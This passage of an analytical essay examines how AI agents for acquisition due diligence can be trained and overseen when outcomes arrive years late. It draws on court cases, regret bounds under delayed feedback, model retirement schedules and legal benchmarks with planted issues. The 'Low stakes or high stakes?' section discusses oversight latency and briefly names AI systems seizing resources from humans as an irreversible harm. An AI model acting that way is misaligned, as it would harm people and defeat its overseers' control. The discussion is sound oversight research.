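In July 2019 the UK's data regulator, the ICO, announced that it intended to fine Marriott £99.2 million (HSF Kramer, 2019). It said Marriott had "failed to undertake sufficient due diligence" during the purchase, according to ITPro's *Marriott fined £99m for 2018 data breach*. The final fine in October 2020 was £18.4 million, 81% less, and the ICO's emphasis had changed. Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020) quotes its new position that diligence is "not time-limited or a 'one-off' requirement", because Marriott had a continuing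 duty to secure the systems it had bought. The data protection law behind the fine took effect only in May 2018, 20 months after closing. The fine therefore punished Marriott for how it ran the systems, not for its review before the purchase.

American courts decided the cases on other grounds. Will rejected the shareholders' complaint about the review because they sued more than three years after closing, about ten weeks too late. In *In re Marriott International, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the US District Court for the District of Maryland dismissed investors' claims that Marriott had misled them about its diligence and other matters. That decision depended on Marriott's public statements, which can be true even if the review was poor. In *Maldini v. Marriott International Inc* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, an appeals court, rejected guests' class actions for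 a second time because of a clause in which the guests had waived the right to bring them.

Besides the British fine, Marriott agreed to pay $52 million to settle with US states, according to NYU's *Marriott’s Settlement with the FTC*. The two total about $76 million, or 0.6% of the $13 billion purchase price, excluding legal fees, repairs and lost business. The state settlements also cover a later breach of Marriott's own network, so not all of this total is a cost of buying Starwood.

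### Hewlett-Packard and Autonomy

Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought the British software company Autonomy in 2011 for $11.1 billion. It accused Autonomy's chief executive, Mike Lynch, and its finance chief, Sushovan Hussain, of inflating the company's value. Brick Court Chambers' *Quantum judgment in HP/Autonomy fraud trial* (2025) and Colliander (2026), in *Slaget om 920 miljoner pund*, describe how the dispute unfolded:

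| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | HP writes down Autonomy's value by $8.8 billion |
| 2015 | HP sues Lynch and Hussain in London |
| May 2022 | The High Court finds largely for HP but leaves the amount for later |
| June 2024 | Lynch, who dies two months later, is acquitted of related criminal charges in the US |
| July 2025 | The High Court puts HP's loss from overpaying at nearly £698 million |
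| March 2026 | Interest and costs bring the total to £920 million, and the High Court refuses permission to appeal |
| August 2026 | The Court of Appeal allows Lynch's estate to appeal on four of 14 grounds |

HP claimed that the two men had misstated Autonomy's performance both in its published results and directly to HP. If so, the reviewers were working partly from falsified material. They could still have asked to trace a sample of reported sales to contracts, deliveries and payments. The damages included $47.5 million for losses on hardware sales and other transactions, according to Computer Weekly's *Judge questions HPs exaggerated Autonomy loss claim*. A sample that included one of the hardware sales might have led a reviewer to ask why a software company was selling hardware. It is harder to know whether Autonomy would have handed over the documents and whether they would have exposed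 the false accounting.

The court could rule for HP without answering those questions. In English law, people who commit fraud generally cannot escape liability by arguing that the victim should have checked more carefully. HP's victory therefore establishes that it was deceived, but not whether a better review would have uncovered the deception.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of HP's loss came from the false accounts. Insurance Journal's *Mike Lynch’s Estate Refused Permission to Appeal in UK HP-Autonomy Case* (2026) reports that Lynch blamed HP for failing to integrate Autonomy. The judge, Robert Hildyard, concluded that HP would still have bought the company if it had known the truth, but at a lower price, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Quantum awarded in HP’s claim against former CEO and CFO of Autonomy*. TechMarketView's *HPE awarded £730m damages in Mike Lynch/Autonomy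 case* (2025) reports that he put the corrected value at £23 a share, against the £25.50 HP paid. That 10% overpayment was just over $1 billion at 2011 exchange rates, about an eighth of the write-down. Hildyard called HP's original claim of about $5 billion "always substantially exaggerated".

Even reports of the same award give different figures. CMS's *Autonomy Securities Litigation* gives £646 million, which is the part awarded under one statute, while TechMarketView gives £730 million and Simmons & Simmons £740 million. Anyone using such figures to score due diligence reviews would have to check what each one includes.

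Lynch's American acquittal does not necessarily contradict the English ruling, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil judgment. The pending appeal covers whether Lynch knew about the false accounting, how the court calculated the damages, and which exchange rates it used. A win for the estate on his knowledge could change who has to pay, but the accounts HP's reviewers relied on would still be inaccurate. If it wins on the calculation, the measured cost of the error would fall.

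### JPMorgan and Frank

JPMorgan bought Frank, a start-up that helped students seek college financial aid, for $175 million in 2021. Prosecutors said its founder, Charlie Javice, and her colleagues had padded its list of users with synthetic and purchased data, according to Hoodline (2026). The bank found out in early 2022, when it sent marketing emails to some of the supposed customers and most never arrived. Javice and Frank's former chief growth officer, Olivier Amar, were convicted, and in March 2026 a judge denied them a new trial, Stempel (2026) reports.

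A random check of the list before closing could have uncovered the fraud. Even if only one name in ten had been false, a random sample of 50 would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one false name, though the reviewer would still have had to recognise it. An email to the listed address might have exposed an invented person, but a purchased name can belong to a real person with a working address, so the reviewer would have had to ask whether that person had ever used Frank.

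This check works only if the buyer, or someone independent, chooses the sample and may contact the people in it. If the seller refuses on privacy grounds, the reviewer should report that nobody has verified the customers. An AI agent that read only the files in the data room could find the customer list complete and consistent and still be wrong about the business.

A review could plausibly have uncovered the deception at Frank. The convictions establish the fraud, but a jury can convict without deciding whether the victim took enough care. How far the reviewers were at fault depends on which checks they requested and what access they got.

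The final cost is still unsettled. The court ordered Amar to pay roughly $223 million in restitution, more than the purchase price, but the bank may not receive the money. In July 2026 a Delaware court told JPMorgan to advance millions more for Javice's appeal, according to Law360's *Del. Magistrate Orders JPMorgan To Advance Javice Fees*. JPMorgan is also trying to recover $45 million from three investors in Frank. In November 2026 they argued that the bank had waived those claims, according to Law360's *JPMorgan Can't Reclaim $45M For Frank Fraud, Investors Say*.

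### Turning a dispute into a training label

To train an agent on past deals, a developer needs a label for each review, such as "correct" or "missed an issue". The right label for these deals depends on when the developer assigns it. A year after closing, Marriott's review would have counted as correct because nobody had found the hackers. In July 2019, the developer could have labeled it "missed an issue", citing a regulator's view that the diligence was inadequate. By late 2020, the regulator had based its final decision on Marriott's later conduct instead.

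The choice of loss figure also affects the size of the penalty. If the developer penalises an agent in proportion to the loss from each missed issue, using HP's write-down would make the Autonomy error count about eight times as heavily as using the court's 2025 figure for the overpayment. The agent might then learn to spend far too much time on accounting fraud and too little on other problems.

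The agent also can't learn what to change if its only feedback is the label "missed an issue". Marriott's reviewers may have needed to search for intruders, or to make sure the board heard about the weaknesses they had found. HP's may have needed to trace sales back to contracts, and JPMorgan's may have needed to contact customers. If the developer penalizes every step of a failed review equally, the agent could learn to avoid steps that were sound. It could also learn to raise alarms about every target, since that would have produced a warning in all three deals.

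Recording several facts separately would help:

- whether something was wrong at closing;
- whether the reviewers could have found it;
- whether they reported it, and to whom;
- how much it cost.

Each entry needs a date and a source so that the developer can correct it after an appeal. Some entries will become reliable long before others. For example, by the end of 2018 it was clear that hackers had been in Starwood's network before the purchase, but the cost was not yet known. The quality of the review is still disputed.

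Whether reviewers could have found a problem is often the hardest entry to fill in, and lawsuits may never settle it. A specialist could examine the original data room and give an opinion, though knowing how the deal turned out can bias it. This works only if someone has kept the documents, the questions put to the seller and any refusals. Keeping such records is easier with AI agents, because software can log every file they open and every query they make. For the scale-maker with unpaid California sales tax, the log would show whether the agent never opened the shipping spreadsheet or opened it and failed to connect it to the tax, two errors that call for different training.

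### Famous failures and missing ones

These three famous cases don't show how often reviews fail, because we don't know how many reviews succeeded. People write about these deals because the companies were large and the losses led to years of litigation. If reviewers at another bank had asked to contact a start-up's customers, become suspicious and advised against the purchase, there would probably be no court judgment about it.

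The mix of problems is unrepresentative too. Two of the three deals involved fraud, whereas late insurance claims often concern tax and compliance. An agent tested only on famous failures might be good at spotting invented customers but overlook unpaid sales tax.

All three reviews also predate today's AI agents. A documented case in which an agent missed an issue that surfaced after closing would be valuable, especially if it included the agent's logs. A shortage of such cases, however, would be weak evidence that agents are reliable. Many deals that agents have reviewed are too recent for their problems to have surfaced. When a problem does surface, the buyer may settle privately or sue the seller, and neither requires anyone to identify the software. If the buyer blames its lawyers, the dispute may be about the lawyer who approved the report rather than the agent that drafted it.

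Public rulings can take much longer than insurance claims. The High Court found Lynch and Hussain liable 11 years after HP bought Autonomy. On that schedule, a court would rule on a 2026 review in about 2037.

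## Theory: what delay costs a learner and its overseer

A law firm that runs AI agents on hundreds of deals a year has to keep choosing which agent to use, and what the agent should check, before it knows how earlier deals turned out. Online learning, the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions with feedback, gives a way to calculate how much worse the delay makes these choices.

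### Regret with and without delay

The standard measure is regret, the gap between what the best single option would have earned over the whole period and what the learner actually earned. If rₜ(a) is the reward for using option a in review t, and aₜ is the option the learner chose, then the regret after n reviews is

Rₙ = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

Agents A and B from the earlier comparison have eventual claim rates of 15% and 10%. Over 5,000 reviews, B alone would lead to about 500 claims. A firm that gave the first 1,500 reviews to A and the rest to B would expect 575, and the 75 extra claims are its regret. When results arrive without delay, good methods typically keep regret to around √n over n reviews, so the average regret per review shrinks towards zero as results accumulate.

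Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how delay changes this. If the outcomes come from a stable random process, with the same odds in every review, delay adds to regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ × G*ᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is on average than the best option, and G*ᵢ is the largest number of results for option i that the learner is ever waiting for at once (strictly, its expected value). If the outcomes can follow any pattern, including one that an adversary picks to mislead the learner, delay multiplies regret:

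regret with delay ≤ (G* + 1) × f(n / (G* + 1))

Here f(n) is the upper bound on regret without delay, and G* is the largest combined backlog of all options. When f(n) is √n, the right-hand side is √(G* + 1) times √n.

Both formulas depend on the backlog, and the proofs show why. For the adversarial case, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy makes one decision and waits for the result before making another, so it learns as if there were no delay. The method needs a new copy only when all the others are waiting, so it uses G* + 1 copies in total. Because the copies don't share what they learn, each one has to learn from scratch from its own small portion of the reviews.

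In the stable random case, one result for agent A is as informative as any other, so a single learner can queue results and use whichever has arrived. Delay adds loss only through the reviews the learner gives to a worse agent before the first results come back, and there are at most G*ᵢ of those.

These are upper limits for particular methods. Matching lower limits, which would prove that no method can do better, exist only for cases where the learner also finds out what its rejected options would have earned.

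### 1,500 reviews before the first lesson

A firm that does 500 reviews a year and waits three years for each result does up to 1,500 reviews before it can learn from the first. After that, it learns from one old review each time it does a new one, so the backlog of reviews awaiting results stays at 1,500. Random variation in the delay makes little difference. If the average wait is 1,500 reviews, the largest backlog in the first 5,000 reviews should be no more than about 1,750, according to Joulani and colleagues' formula for random delays.

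With agents A and B, delay in the stable random case adds a loss of at most 0.05 × 1,500 = 75 claims, however many years the firm continues. The adversarial case is much worse. If we count the largest possible loss in one review as 1 and ignore constant factors, delay raises the limit on regret over ten years from √5,000, or about 71, to √(5,000 × 1,501), or about 2,740. The average limit per review rises from 1.4% of the largest possible loss to 55%, so it guarantees very little.

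Doubling the volume to 1,000 reviews a year also doubles the number completed before the first results arrive, to 3,000. In the stable case, the number of extra claims rises to as many as 150. In the adversarial case, the average regret stays at 55%, because it depends on the delay as a fraction of the whole period, and a larger firm still waits three of the ten years for its first results. Without delay, doubling the number of reviews would have cut the average regret by about 30%.

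### One learner instead of 1,501

Running 1,501 separate learners is impractical. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) describes a single learner that updates whenever a result arrives and doesn't need to know the delays in advance. The method applies to choices that can vary smoothly, such as how to divide a reviewer's hours between tax, contracts and employment. The losses must be convex, which roughly means that small improvements always lead towards the best choice.

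They split regret into two parts. One is the regret the learner would have had without delay, taking the results in the order they arrived. The other is drift, which is how far the learner's choice moves between making a decision and seeing its result. A learner that changes its choice gradually has little drift, so a late result is still nearly right for its current choice.

The improvement is largest when the learner sees only the loss from its own choice, as a firm usually does. Earlier work bounded the delay's contribution by the smaller of √(n × d_max) and (n × d_tot)^(1/3), where d_max is the longest delay and d_tot is the sum of all the delays, both counted in reviews. Ryabchenko and colleagues reduce this bound to √d_tot. The new bound is no better if every result takes three years, because d_tot is then about n × d_max. If instead 4,900 of 5,000 results take one year and 100 take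 five years, the bound falls from about 2,400 to about 1,600.

For strongly convex losses, which rise steeply away from the best choice, the largest backlog can replace the longest delay in the formula. This matters because a single case like Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Autonomy, where the ruling took 11 years, greatly increases the longest delay but adds only one to the backlog. If the learner also observes how a small change in its choice would have changed the loss, the new method only matches known limits, though with a simpler proof.

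### Finding the step that caused the loss

When a result arrives, the learner still has to work out which of its earlier steps caused it. This credit assignment problem is separate from the wait. It can be hard even when there is almost no wait, as when an agent opens 2,000 files and gets a grade the same afternoon. If the agent makes a single yes-or-no decision, it has only one step to consider, even if the result takes three years.

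Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, handles long sequences of steps badly. Temporal-difference methods pass information about the outcome back from step to step, and may need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Monte Carlo methods average the outcomes of whole runs, so their estimates are noisy. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the final reward among the steps that earned it.

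Their method first trains a neural network on completed runs to predict the final outcome from the full sequence of situations and actions. The network then makes a new prediction after each action in a run, and the change from one prediction to the next becomes that action's credit. Finally, the agent trains on these credits as if they were immediate rewards. With invented figures, a review of the scale-maker that never charged its California customers sales tax might look like this:

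| Agent's step | Predicted loss | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the tax folder | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Sees complete Nevada returns and opens the sales folder | $90,000 | +$10,000 |
| Sees shipments to California and moves on to employment contracts | $750,000 | −$660,000 |
| Reports no tax problem | $800,000 | −$50,000 |

The credits add up to the $800,000 loss, but most of the penalty goes to the step where the agent moved on. Part of that penalty reflects bad news in the spreadsheet rather than a bad choice. That part would be the same whatever the agent did next, so it cancels when the agent compares its options. If looking for a California return at that step would have received a credit of −$60,000, the agent learns that looking was worth $600,000 more than moving on.

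The total reward for every run stays the same, so the best strategy does too, even if the network shares out the credit badly. Good sharing makes learning faster. If the sharing is perfect, no step changes how much credit to expect later, so the agent only has to average the credit for each action in each situation. On artificial tasks, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods. It also improved scores on Atari video games, especially those with delayed rewards.

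Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that a later state can hide the step that caused an outcome. In diligence, the words "no tax problem" in the final report might predict the loss so well that the network attributes the loss to the report instead of the skipped check. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler method, IRCR, that gives every step an equal share of the outcome. IRCR therefore penalises sound steps along with bad ones until the results are averaged over many reviews.

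None of this shortens the wait, because the network trains only on completed runs, and a diligence review doesn't count as complete until its result is known. With a three-year delay, RUDDER has nothing to train on for the first three years. After that, the network could score a new review on the day it ends, but the score would be a forecast based on earlier deals, made before anyone knows how the new one turned out.

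### Where diligence breaks the assumptions

Joulani and colleagues' result for the stable random case assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. In diligence it does, because a claim can arrive within months, while a deal can be counted as clean only after years without one. Every outcome that arrives in a new agent's first year is therefore a claim. A learner that updated on each arrival would calculate a 100% failure rate for whichever agent it had used and would switch to one it had never tried.

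Early claims don't shrink the backlog much either. If 18% of deals produce a claim after an average of 1.3 years, and the firm waits three years before treating the others as clean, the average wait is still 2.7 years, which leaves a backlog of about 1,350 reviews.

The formula for random delays applies only if the average delay is finite, but some results never arrive. A debt that no auditor ever finds has an infinite delay, so the backlog keeps growing. Ryabchenko and colleagues offer a variant that skips very late results and adds at most a constant amount of regret for each one skipped. If one result in ten never comes, that added regret grows in proportion to the number of reviews, and the average regret need not fall to zero. The firm could instead count a deal as clean if no error surfaces within three years. The delays would then be finite, but the learner would favour an agent whose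 mistakes tend to stay hidden.

Rare, very large losses also loosen the regret limits, because the formulas require a ceiling on the loss from any one decision and the limits scale with that ceiling. If a typical missed issue costs $500,000 but the worst could cost $500 million, limiting average regret to 5% of the ceiling would still allow $25 million per review, 50 times the loss the firm usually wants to prevent.

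A learner can focus on the worst cases instead of the average. *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The method requires a cap on losses and a known maximum delay, and its guarantee no longer holds if a result takes longer than that. It estimates the worst cases from repeated samples of the same decision under the same conditions. Real acquisitions don't provide such samples, and at 500 reviews a year the worst 1% is only five deals, all different.

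Changes in the law undermine the stable random case, because delayed results reflect the odds before the change. For three years after the *Wayfair* decision on sales tax, a learner with a three-year delay would have received results only from reviews done before the decision, many of which would have suggested that checking remote sales was a waste of time. Wang and colleagues measure performance against the best choice at each moment, and their limit includes the maximum delay multiplied by the total movement of that best choice. They note that this product comes from a worst-case argument and may be avoidable. A firm can also tell its agents about a published change in the law without waiting for any losses, but it can't do this for an unannounced change in which companies a tax agency audits.

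If sellers learn what buyers' agents overlook, they may also change how they arrange their records to exploit it. Ryabchenko and colleagues assume that losses and delays don't depend on the learner's past choices, and for learners that see only their own losses, they leave the strategic case to future work. Diligence is probably less hostile than the adversarial case, since most sellers aren't trying to defeat a particular agent, but it isn't stable enough for the additive formula to be a reliable guarantee.

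### Models retired before their errors appear

Regret also assumes that the options remain available, so that what the firm learns about agent A can change how often it uses that agent. Commercial models are rarely available long enough for that. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of shutdown dates and Google's *Model versions* give the following schedules. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the starting date is the one in the model's technical name.

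| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |

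Newer models may not last much longer. Anthropic promises only that it won't retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models.

Suppose every deal closes as soon as its review ends, and a firm uses a model at a steady rate for 14 months before retiring it. If claims arrive at the pace in Aon's data, only about 28% of the claims from the model's reviews will have arrived by then. Most of the evidence about the model will therefore arrive after the firm has stopped using it.

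The firm may not know which model did a review. Google announced that from 1 December 2026 it would send developers' requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026). If the firm logged only the name of the model it requested, it would attribute the new model's work to the old one.

When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained further on their own examples. From 6 January 2027, customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform. A firm that had spent three years collecting outcomes for fine-tuning would need another way to use them.

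The outcomes are still valuable because much of what they reveal is about the target company. Once an auditor has found the scale-maker's California debt, anyone who kept the data room can give it to a new agent and see whether the agent finds the debt. The firm can then use one late result to grade every agent it might deploy, including ones built after the deal. In learning theory terms, the firm moves from seeing only the result of its own choice towards seeing the result of every choice. The replay is imperfect because the new agent can't ask the seller new questions, and its training data may include news of what went wrong. Lessons about checklists, document handling and lawyers' checkpoints also remain useful when the firm changes models.

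### Low stakes or high stakes?

Whether a long delay is tolerable depends on how much can go wrong before the overseer corrects the agent. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. In such a setting, the overseer can correct errors before they add up to much. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do serious harm before any retraining happens.

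In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause if the system behaves well afterwards, and the latency k is the number of decisions between collecting data and using a system trained on it. The goal is to keep total losses over T decisions within about ρk√T of a well-behaved system's, which is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

For a fixed delay, Ryabchenko and colleagues cite earlier work with a smaller gap, of the order of ρ√(kT). This makes it possible to estimate how long a firm would need before the gap fell below 1% of the money its clients spend on acquisitions. Assume 500 reviews a year, an average price of $40 million, and no constant factors. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of informal notes on Christiano's idea, suggests a latency of one to three months, so the last column uses two:

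| Largest possible loss in one review | Feedback after three years | Feedback after two months |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | 12 years | 8 months |
| $40 million | 30,000 years | About 1,700 years |

Diligence counts as high-stakes if the only feedback is the eventual outcome. Even if losses never exceeded $800,000, the firm would need 12 years of stable conditions, and it would replace its models many times in that period. If a missed fraud could make the whole purchase worthless, no realistic number of reviews would be enough. Retraining also comes too late for a buyer who has already closed the deal. The buyer of the scale-maker may make only one such purchase, so it can't average its results over thousands of deals as a large firm can.

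There is a good case, however, that most missed issues are an ordinary business cost and that a firm can tolerate learning from them slowly. Suppose an agent always overlooks sales tax owed to other states, and one target in 50 has a debt like the scale-maker's. In the 1,500 reviews before the first lesson, the agent would miss 30 debts worth $24 million in total, or 0.04% of the $60 billion that clients would have paid for the 1,500 companies. Insurance can spread such losses, and unpaid tax is very different from the irreversible harms that worry Christiano, such as AI systems seizing resources from humans.

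This argument works for an insurer or a large firm facing many moderate, unrelated debts. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a setting is low-stakes only if the worst loss is limited and the average loss is small. HP overpaid for Autonomy by just over $1 billion, more than 40 times the $24 million in the example.

The other side's better argument is that the overseer doesn't need to wait for outcomes. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that produce no feedback for years, so he aims for decisions that are good given what people can know at the time. If a competent judge can grade a review within a week, the latency is the time it takes to retrain, and a three-year wait for the auditor matters much less. Routine tax and contract problems would then count as low-stakes.

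It would do so only if the judge can see the errors. If the judge also overlooks the scale-maker's shipping spreadsheet, the firm could retrain its agent every month and still have to wait to learn about the California debt from the auditor.

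## Tests with planted issues: what AI agents find and miss

An overseer can plant a problem in the documents an agent reviews instead of waiting years for an auditor to find one. To test an agent on the scale-maker's sales tax, a test author could write company records in which a spreadsheet lists shipments to California but the tax folder contains no California return. Because the author knows the debt is there, they can immediately count a report of "no tax problem" as a miss. Other agents can then review the same records, so they all face a test of the same difficulty.

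Such a test also needs far fewer cases than an analysis of claims records. In the earlier example, an overseer needed nearly 3,000 deals per agent to show that one missed half as many issues as the other. If one agent misses 20% of planted issues and another misses 10%, the same formula shows that the overseer needs about 200 issues per agent, and one large set of documents can contain dozens. The true number is somewhat higher because issues in the same documents are not independent. It is harder to establish whether an agent that finds planted issues will also find real ones.

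### Harvey's synthetic data rooms

Harvey, the legal AI company, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026, with 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent has to find contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team. The task contains nine planted issues and 57 pass-or-fail criteria. Each issue has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. A language model judges whether the memo meets each criterion.

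In July 2026 Harvey extended the benchmark to whole data rooms. Pereyra's example is a fictional cloud-security company with more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Some planted issues sit in a single clause, some depend on a missing file, and the rest require several documents. One issue that spans several documents is the company's risky view of "copyleft" software licences, which can oblige a company to publish its own code. An agent can recognise the danger only by combining lawyers' memos with technical specifications.

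No current agent can hold 45 million tokens in context at once, and summaries made along the way lose details that matter later. Pereyra adds that developers train most agents to quickly find the relevant part of a large collection, such as one function in a program. They search for keywords and open a few promising files, but diligence requires looking everywhere. The scale-maker's debt would be hard to find this way because no document mentions a California tax problem.

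### How much of the room agents read

Harvey reported that by August 2026, no standard model or coding agent had passed more than 43.8% of the criteria in these data rooms. Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence* later gave fuller results for 50 rooms that the developers kept out of training. Rooms in the benchmark have up to 5,000 documents and 80 million tokens.

In the standard setup, a single agent with a few search and reading tools never read more than 1% of a data room. Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* reports that the strongest models often read about 90% of much smaller document collections. A good result on a small test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a large data room.

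Harvey and Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, then tried a different division of labour. A root agent splits the room into portions, sends them to sub-agents with instructions, and writes the memo from what they return. This helped all the more when the developers trained the root agent on similar tasks:

| Setup | Criteria passed | Share of the room read |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, average of seven models | 23.3% | Under 1% |
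| Root agent with sub-agents, average of the same seven | 62.4% | Close to all in most runs |
| Qwen3.5-122B as root agent, before training | 29.9% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-122B as root agent, after training | 63.0% | 96% |

Giving agents the ability to delegate does not ensure that they use it. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, could have created sub-agents but never did. They stopped reading early and passed 24.6% and 12.0% of the criteria, respectively.

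The trained agent covered 96% of the material but still failed 37% of the criteria. A passage counts as covered if it reached any of the models involved. One sub-agent can therefore read the scale-maker's tax folder correctly and another its shipping records, but the debt will still go unnoticed if the root agent doesn't connect the two. In Harvey's experiments, changing the root model moved the score by about 38 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for changing the sub-agents. The root also decides how much to delegate, so this gap reflects more than its skill at connecting documents. The averages combine direct, missing-file and multi-document issues, which an overseer would want to see separately.

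Scores also vary with which rooms are used. The open model GLM-5.2, as root agent, passed 65.4% of the criteria on the 50 rooms but 46.1% on a separate set of 20. A firm that saw just one of these figures could badly misjudge how the model would do on its own deals.

Cost is unlikely to stop firms from running such tests. With Claude Opus 5 as the root agent, a review costs about $7 in model fees, or $350 for all 50 rooms, not counting the judge.

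### 96% of the criteria, 27% of the tasks

Agents now pass nearly all the criteria on the original benchmark, which has smaller collections of documents, but they complete few tasks. A task is complete only if the work meets every criterion. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks as of 19 November. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks. The final score is the average from two AI judges.

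The two percentages are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. The whole benchmark has over 75,000 criteria for more than 1,200 tasks, or about 62 per task. If the agent had a 96.3% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 62 would be

0.963⁶² ≈ 0.097

If failures were independent, the agent would complete about 10% of the tasks. The actual figure is nearly three times higher, so the failures must cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. Differences in task length explain part of this. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 94, the average would still be 62, but the agent would complete about 18% of the tasks even with independent failures. Other failures share a cause, such as a misread contract that makes the facts, the amount and the advice all wrong.

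At the other extreme, the agent might fail only by overlooking whole issues. The software-company task has about six criteria per issue. At that ratio, a task of average length would have about ten issues, and an agent that overlooked 3.7% of issues and handled the rest perfectly would complete about 69% of tasks (0.963¹⁰). The actual completion rate is far lower, so many of the failures are probably smaller errors in issues the agent did find, such as a wrong amount or an omitted deadline. Therefore, neither 96.3% nor 27.1% is the agent's recall, the share of issues it found.

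Grupen and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". The buyer negotiates over the risks in the memo, and a missing one may cost more than all the others together. At a 96.3% pass rate, the average task still has two or three failed criteria, and the memo doesn't show where they are. The supervising lawyer would probably notice and redo a memo that was wrong in half its conclusions, but has much less reason to recheck one with a single gap.

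This is also why, when agents already pass most criteria, passing a few more can greatly increase the share of tasks they complete. When Harvey had agents write running notes as they read, the share of criteria passed rose by only 5 to 7 percentage points, but the share of tasks completed rose 2.6-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7-fold for GPT-5.5.

But the strict rule treats a wrong severity rating as harshly as an unreported $800,000 debt. A buyer would prefer an agent that made ten formatting mistakes to one that missed the debt, although the first might complete fewer tasks. A better score for diligence would be the share of planted issues found, both unweighted and weighted by the money at stake. Many of the criteria already include the amounts. The strict rule is even less informative for the large data rooms. One of them, for a fictional bank, has 571 criteria. If failures were independent,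 an agent would have to pass each one 99.88% of the time to have an even chance of completing the task. No model has completed any of the 50 rooms in the standard setup, which is unsurprising at a 23.3% pass rate.

Performance is improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a July 2026 run of the original benchmark in which the best model completed 14.2% of tasks and met 93.6% of criteria, while 13 of 28 models completed no tasks. The top score had risen to 27.1% by November, but Artificial Analysis used different software and a different judge, so the rise is only a rough guide to the pace. With 120 tasks, chance alone could also move the leader's November score by about eight percentage points either way. The runners-up completed 25%, so the order could easily change on another set of tasks.

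### Finding a fact and not using it

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 21 finance tasks covering valuation, due diligence, lending decisions and financial modelling. The tasks take a professional an average of 27.1 hours each. Each task uses real records with identifying details removed, with an average of 19 files, and is graded on an average of 84 criteria. The best of 22 model configurations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria, but its lead over the next three was too small to be statistically reliable.

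In one task, the agent has to work out how much to offer for a company. The seller's terms let the buyer choose the closing date, and one group of shareholders must receive $18.5 million in cash at closing. After the third anniversary of an earlier share issue, that group is entitled to a larger share of the price. Closing on 1 April 2026 therefore lowers the offer needed to satisfy them from $52.06 million to $50.80 million, a saving of about $1.25 million. Frontier models missed the saving in every attempt, although in several they found the buyer's right to choose the date.

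The agents had the relevant fact but did not work out what it would change. This is the same kind of mistake as seeing shipments to California and not looking for a California tax return. Running the agent again would not have helped. Each configuration made ten attempts at every task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of finding the saving, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand times. An overseer who compared the ten reports would have seen them agree and might have been reassured.

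Hahn and colleagues also found agents doing correct calculations on wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents used the wrong earnings figure to calculate how much a company could borrow. In a drug royalty task, they applied the payment rules to a sales forecast that omitted a sales channel. One such error can make the valuation, the fees and the final recommendation wrong, so the number of failed criteria overstates the number of separate mistakes.

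The criteria cover the agent's steps as well as its answer. By contrast, Hahn and colleagues report that the Westworld Finance Diligence Bench awards points only for the final output, although its developer, Halluminate, also studies the agents' steps. They object that an investment committee would not trust a correct number without a source. Halluminate sells training environments and tests to AI developers. AI Engineer's *Halluminate* describes the benchmark as 88 acquisition problems drawn from anonymised private deals, which agents work on with desktop applications and other tools.

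Halluminate's choice has some merit for measuring missed issues, because a buyer gains nothing from an agent that opens the right file but leaves the problem out of its report. The record of the agent's steps is more useful for deciding how to retrain it.

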